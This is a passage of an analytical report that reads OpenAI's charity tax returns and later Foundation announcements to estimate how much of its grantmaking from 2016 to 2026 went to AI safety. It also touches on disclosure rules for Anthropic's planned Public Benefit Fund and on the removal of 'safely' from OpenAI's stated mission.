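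The company's accounts can also show what the gifts cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors included a non-cash expense related to its charitable giving. Such an expense helps investors understand how much value is going to charity, but a single total can't show which charities benefit or whether any work on AI safety.

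Securities filings may matter even more for Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund. Subject to shareholder approval, the company plans to commit 5% of its shares to the fund, or about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion listing value. Its board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a charity so that it could choose freely between forms of giving. The fund therefore doesn't have to file Form 990. If it gave $10 million to a US safety laboratory, Anthropic's accounts could include the gift in a much larger total, and the laboratory's return could leave out the donor's name. If the OpenAI Foundation made the same grant directly, it would have to name the laboratory on Schedule I.

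## What the records show about safety spending so far

OpenAI's tax returns list about $6.6 million in grants for AI safety from 2019 to 2024, nearly all of it in 2024. In 2025 almost all the charity's grants went to community groups. In 2026 the foundation approved far more than it had given in all earlier years combined, probably including at least $130 million for AI resilience. But no public record names a group that received any of that money for AI model safety.

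### From research lab to grantmaker, 2016 to 2023

In its first three years the charity was the research lab, so it spent its money mainly on its own work. According to ProPublica, its expenses for 2016 to 2018 were $91.5 million, about three times what it spent in the next six years combined. Some of this presumably paid for safety research, but the tax form has no line for it. For example, the 2018 return lists a salary of $384,167 for Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, without showing how much of his work concerned safety.

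The research moved to the new for-profit in 2019, and the charity's expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million. Since then, grants have been its main way to support safety research outside the company. This table counts a grant as one for AI safety only if its stated purpose or the recipient's name refers to AI safety or alignment:

| Tax year | Total grants | Recipients | Largest grant | For AI safety |
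|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $150,000 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | $10,250,005 | UBI Charitable and several others | $10,000,000 to UBI Charitable | None stated |
| 2021 | $75,000 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $363,333 | 2 organisations | $333,333 to Duke University | None stated |
| 2023 | $2,641,712 | 17 organisations and 2 individuals | $395,000 to New York University | $333,333 |
| 2024 | $7,610,333 | 21 organisations | $1,000,000 to Meridian Prime | $6,260,333 |
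| 2025 | About $41 million | More than 200 organisations | – | None identified |

The 2019 and 2021 totals come from the comparison columns on the next year's returns, which don't list recipients. Together they are about 1% of the grants from 2019 to 2024, so they could hardly change the result.

Almost 98% of the 2020 total was a single $10 million grant to UBI Charitable, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces data from nonprofit returns. The grant was presumably for the basic income study that OpenAI mentions on later returns. The rest went to groups such as Black Girls Code and the ACLU Foundation. The only purpose listed is "Support", but the recipients are well known enough that these clearly weren't grants for AI safety.

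Duke University's grants are harder to classify. OpenAI's 2022 return gives the purpose of a $333,333 grant to Duke only as "Research Support". A year later Duke received the same amount for "Research AI Morality". The two grants may well have paid for the same project, but a reader in 2023 could not have known what that project was.

The amount is also a third of $1 million, which suggests a grant paid in three equal yearly instalments. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received $333,333 in both 2023 and 2024. If these payments were instalments, OpenAI reported each one separately instead of reporting the full grant in the first year, so anyone reading a single return would have seen only a third of it. This isn't certain, because the 2024 return lists no third payment to Duke.

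### What counted as safety in 2023

The share of 2023 grant money that counts as safety spending can depend heavily on how safety is defined. OpenAI's return for that year lists one grant with an explicit safety purpose, $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, which was 13% of the grant total.

Seven other US organisations received $748,000 for what look like parts of a single programme, with purposes such as "Democratic AI Inputs Grant". According to a note on the return, OpenAI was funding experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. It's reasonable to call this alignment research, since a developer can't align a model with what people want without a way to find out what that is. It could also reasonably be called political science, and none of it would help a developer tell whether a model was deceiving its users.

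Suppose a reader counts the democratic grants, the Duke project on morality and all the unspecified AI research. In dollars, the total is then

333,333 + 333,333 + 748,000 + 106,000 + 326,046 = 1,846,712

or 70% of the year's grants. The $106,000 went to an individual in the US for research on AI systems, and the $326,046 went abroad. So two careful people could read the same return and conclude that safety received 13% or 70% of the money.

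Schedule F lists two organisations in East Asia, which received $104,000 and $2,000, and two in Europe, which received $110,000 and $72,000. All four rows give the purpose as "AI Research" and leave the name blank, so nobody can look up the grantees to find out whether the foreign grants funded safety work.

The 2023 return also describes more than $15 million of grants and credits for using OpenAI's models. That total is nearly six times what the charity itself gave, because it includes support from the for-profit companies. OpenAI listed the total in Part III's programme descriptions, among milestones it achieved "through its control of" those companies. The 2024 return similarly lists the company's research on training models to follow written safety rules. Someone who read only these descriptions could credit the charity with safety work it didn't pay for.

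Part III doesn't show how spending was split between causes either. OpenAI described all its charitable work there as a single programme on its returns for 2020 and for 2022 to 2024, so the only way to find the safety total is to add up the safety grants listed on the grant schedules.

### The 2024 safety grants

Grantable reports that OpenAI made 22 grants worth $7.6 million in 2024, and OpenAI's return confirms both figures. Schedule I has 22 rows, which add up to the $7,610,333 total on the first page. Two of the rows, for $102,000 and $170,000, are for the University of Michigan, so there were only 21 recipients. The return's own tally of 21 charities and one other organisation counts the university twice.

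Grantable is less reliable for tracking how OpenAI's grantmaking has changed. Its profile lists 22 grants "across all recorded years", so it leaves out the 13 US organisations on the 2023 return, leaving readers with nothing to compare with 2024.

By stated purpose, the 2024 grants were:

| Purpose | Rows | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 | 65% |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | $1,000,000 | 13% |
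| Research to ensure AI safety | 1 | $333,333 | 4% |
| Economic opportunity, education, farming and other causes | 6 | $1,350,000 | 18% |

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each, the largest grants in that group. All 14 rows have the same purpose, "Superalignment Research Grant". That is enough to classify the money as model safety spending, but not for a specialist to judge whether the projects were any good.

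The $1 million for the AI Safety Fund went to Meridian Prime, an organisation presumably connected to the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund at the time. The fund's announcement didn't include the size of OpenAI's contribution, but this row shows that it was at least $1 million and that the charity paid that part.

Some of that fund's grants are for biosecurity or cybersecurity. Not counting the fund, model safety received $5.26 million in 2024, or 69% of the charity's grants. Counting it raises the share to 82%. The range is much narrower than for 2023 because most of the 2024 labels are clear.

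Every dollar the charity granted in 2024 has a named recipient, because it reported no grants to foreign organisations or individuals. In 2023, only 84% of the grant money had a named recipient.

Most of the 2024 money had also left the charity by the end of the year. Its debts of every kind came to $616,733 on 31 December, including $44,762 that it owed to an affiliated company. The unpaid grants can therefore have been no more than

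$616,733 − $44,762 = $571,971

which is 7.5% of the grants it reported. At least 92% of the total was money that grantees already had.

The charity also did little safety work of its own. Its programme expenses exceeded its grants by only $61,733, which was not enough to pay one experienced safety researcher.

### The change to the mission statement

Charities briefly describe their missions on Form 990. OpenAI has changed its description at least twice since 2020, and the latest version doesn't mention safety.

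In its 2020 return, the OpenAI charity wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By the 2022 return, it described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it used the same wording in the 2023 return. In the 2024 return, it replaced this with a single sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

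Besides "safely", the edit removed the earlier versions' description of OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and their aim of spreading AI's benefits widely and evenly. Altman signed the tax return on 17 November 2025, 20 days after the restructuring gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, so the phrase about financial return would have been awkward to keep.

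The missing word is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI uses the new sentence as its mission statement elsewhere, and Zaremba opened the essay on resilience with nearly the same words. The programmes section of the 2024 return still describes the charity as working toward "safe, effective, and productive" AI. The charity's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, not on the tax form.

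The mission statement on the returns has also been a poor guide to the grants. The 2022 return included "safely" in the mission but listed no grant with a stated safety purpose, while the return that dropped the word has the highest share of safety grants on record.

Critics still have a reason to object. They could once quote the charity's description of its mission, in a document its officers sign under penalty of perjury, to argue that OpenAI's directors were neglecting safety. Under the current description, the directors could answer that any broadly beneficial use of AI serves the charity's mission.

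### The 2025 return

The foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in further shares at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot. Its opening balance of about $14 million matches the $14,048,303 in net assets on the 2024 return. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. EconoTimes later reported the same totals.

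The newspaper found that the foundation was wealthier than each of Harvard University, the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation. Its grants equaled about 0.02% of its year-end stake, though that percentage is a little unfair because the foundation had held its new shares for only two months.

Nearly all the 2025 money went to the community groups that the foundation announced in December. In millions of dollars,

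40.5 ÷ 41 ≈ 99%

This assumes that all $40.5 million is on the 2025 return, which is likely because the Associated Press (2025) reported that OpenAI would award the money before the end of the year. The total is rounded and could be anywhere from $40.5 million to $41.5 million, so at most $1 million is left for everything else.

The community grants were not safety grants. The Associated Press found that few of the recipients were dedicated to technology. They included journalism organisations, dance companies and community groups. OpenAI had asked applicants for projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity, but it did not restrict how recipients spent the money.

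Safety grants from OpenAI's charity probably fell by at least 84%, from $6.3 million to no more than $1 million, in the year that OpenAI promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, and they may have fallen to zero. A third instalment of $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety would fit within that limit, but there is no public evidence that the charity paid one.

The estimate would be wrong if some of the $40.5 million in community grants belongs on the 2026 return. If $5 million does, the 2025 return could include up to $6 million of other grants.

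The drop is weak evidence of what the foundation intended. The foundation had no full-time staff of its own until 2026, and a year of negotiations over the restructuring was a difficult time to start a research programme. But its safety grantmaking had almost stopped by the time it made the promise.

### How much the foundation approved in 2026

The foundation's 2026 spending has no tax return yet, so any estimate has to start from its announcements. Those with a published amount are, in millions of dollars, the Alzheimer's programme, two rounds of community grants, the AI resilience grants and the health data programme:

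100 + 9.5 + 50 + 130 + 125 = 414.5

AI resilience is 31% of the $414.5 million total. That total leaves out the jobs programme, which has no published amount. If the jobs grants came to $250 million, the total would rise to $664.5 million and the resilience share would drop to about 20%.

The $1 billion in approvals that 凤凰网 reported is a better denominator. The resilience grants would then be 13% of the total, if the foundation went ahead with all of them.

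The $1 billion figure appears in two Chinese news reports of 4 December, from 凤凰网 and Eastmoney, but not in the Slashdot excerpt or the EconoTimes article. Nobody has published a list of grants that adds up to it. The figure is plausible, though, since the foundation said in March that it would spend exactly that amount.

The amount paid is even less clear. 凤凰网 reports it as "数亿美元" (several hundred million dollars), which could reasonably mean anything from $300 million to $900 million. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* described the March promise as one to "grant out" the money over the next year, which slightly favours counting payments rather than approvals towards the pledge.

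### Bounds for resilience and model safety

The lowest figure for AI resilience that outsiders can confirm is SecureBio's $17.2 million, since both the recipient and the amount are public.

The highest possible figure is what remains of the $1 billion after subtracting the announced programmes that aren't for resilience. In millions of dollars,

1,000 − (100 + 9.5 + 50 + 125) = 715.5

Spending would reach this amount only if every unannounced dollar went to resilience and none to jobs, farming or further medical research, which is very unlikely. If $250 million went to jobs, the maximum would be $465.5 million.

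For AI model safety, the confirmed figure is zero. The maximum is the resilience maximum without SecureBio's grant, which is for detecting outbreaks:

715.5 − 17.2 = 698.3

If the foundation approved only the $130 million that Zaremba described, the most that model safety could have received is $112.8 million.

| | Confirmed by name and amount | If resilience received $130 million | Highest possible |
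|---|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | $17.2 million | $130 million | $715.5 million |
| AI model safety | $0 | $0 to $112.8 million | $698.3 million |

All the figures in the table are for approvals, and the range for payments is even wider. SecureBio hasn't published a payment schedule, so no one can confirm that the foundation has paid any particular sum for resilience. If the foundation had paid $400 million in total, and paid every programme at the same rate, $52 million of the $130 million would have reached grantees. But it might have paid the medical grants or the resilience grants first.

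The figure for resilience is probably above $130 million, since Zaremba wrote in June that there was "more to come" and the foundation has had six months since then to approve other grants. The figure for model safety seems most likely to be in the tens of millions, but this is a guess based on how much importance Zaremba gives to alignment, and no record supports it. An equal split of the $130 million among the programme's four areas would give model safety $32.5 million, or about 3% of all approvals.

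Even so, the foundation has probably increased its safety spending in dollars. Spending just 5% of the resilience money on model safety would have matched the $6.3 million of 2024, and it would be strange for one of the programme's four areas to receive less than that.

The foundation's giving is still a small part of the $25 billion it promised in October. The announced grants for health and resilience total $355 million, or 1.4% of that amount. Including all approvals except the community grants would raise the share to 3.8%, but some of that money is for jobs, which the promise didn't cover. If the foundation kept approving $1 billion every eight months and all of it counted, it would take almost 17 years to reach $25 billion.

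### Which conclusions depend on the definition of safety

A reader's definition of safety can change the result a great deal in some years and hardly at all in others. The narrow column in this table covers only grants that are clearly for model safety. The wide column adds research on AI's values and rules, unspecified AI research and the AI Safety Fund for 2023 and 2024, and the whole of AI resilience for 2026:

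| Year | Narrow share of grants | Wide share of grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13% | 70% |
| 2024 | 69% | 82% |
| 2025 | 0% to 2% | 0% to 2% |
| 2026, approvals | 0% to 70% | 2% to 72% |

The 2023 grant amounts are known, so how much counts as safety spending depends on whether research on democratic rules for AI is included. For 2026, the missing records matter much more than the definition. The two ranges are almost the same because SecureBio's grant is the only one that a reader can firmly place in one column and not the other. If the foundation published its list of resilience grants, each range would shrink to a single number, and the two numbers could be far apart.

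The 2025 figure is low under both definitions in the table. It would stop being low only if the definition were broad enough to count the community groups' job training as resilience work.

Safety's share of the charity's grants has almost certainly fallen since 2024 on both the wide and narrow definitions. On the wide definition, it was 82% in 2024 and at most 72% in 2026, if the announced figures are right. On the narrow definition, it could have stayed the same only if nearly all of the unannounced money went to model safety.

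Averages over several years can mislead because one large grant can change them substantially. From 2019 to 2024, the charity gave $21.1 million, of which 31% had a stated safety purpose. Counting the Duke grants and the wider 2023 research raises this share to 40%. But a $10 million grant to UBI Charitable makes up almost half of the total, and excluding it would raise the 31% to 59%. Similarly, a few very large medical grants could make the foundation's safety share look small in 2026 even if it were funding every good alignment project it could find.
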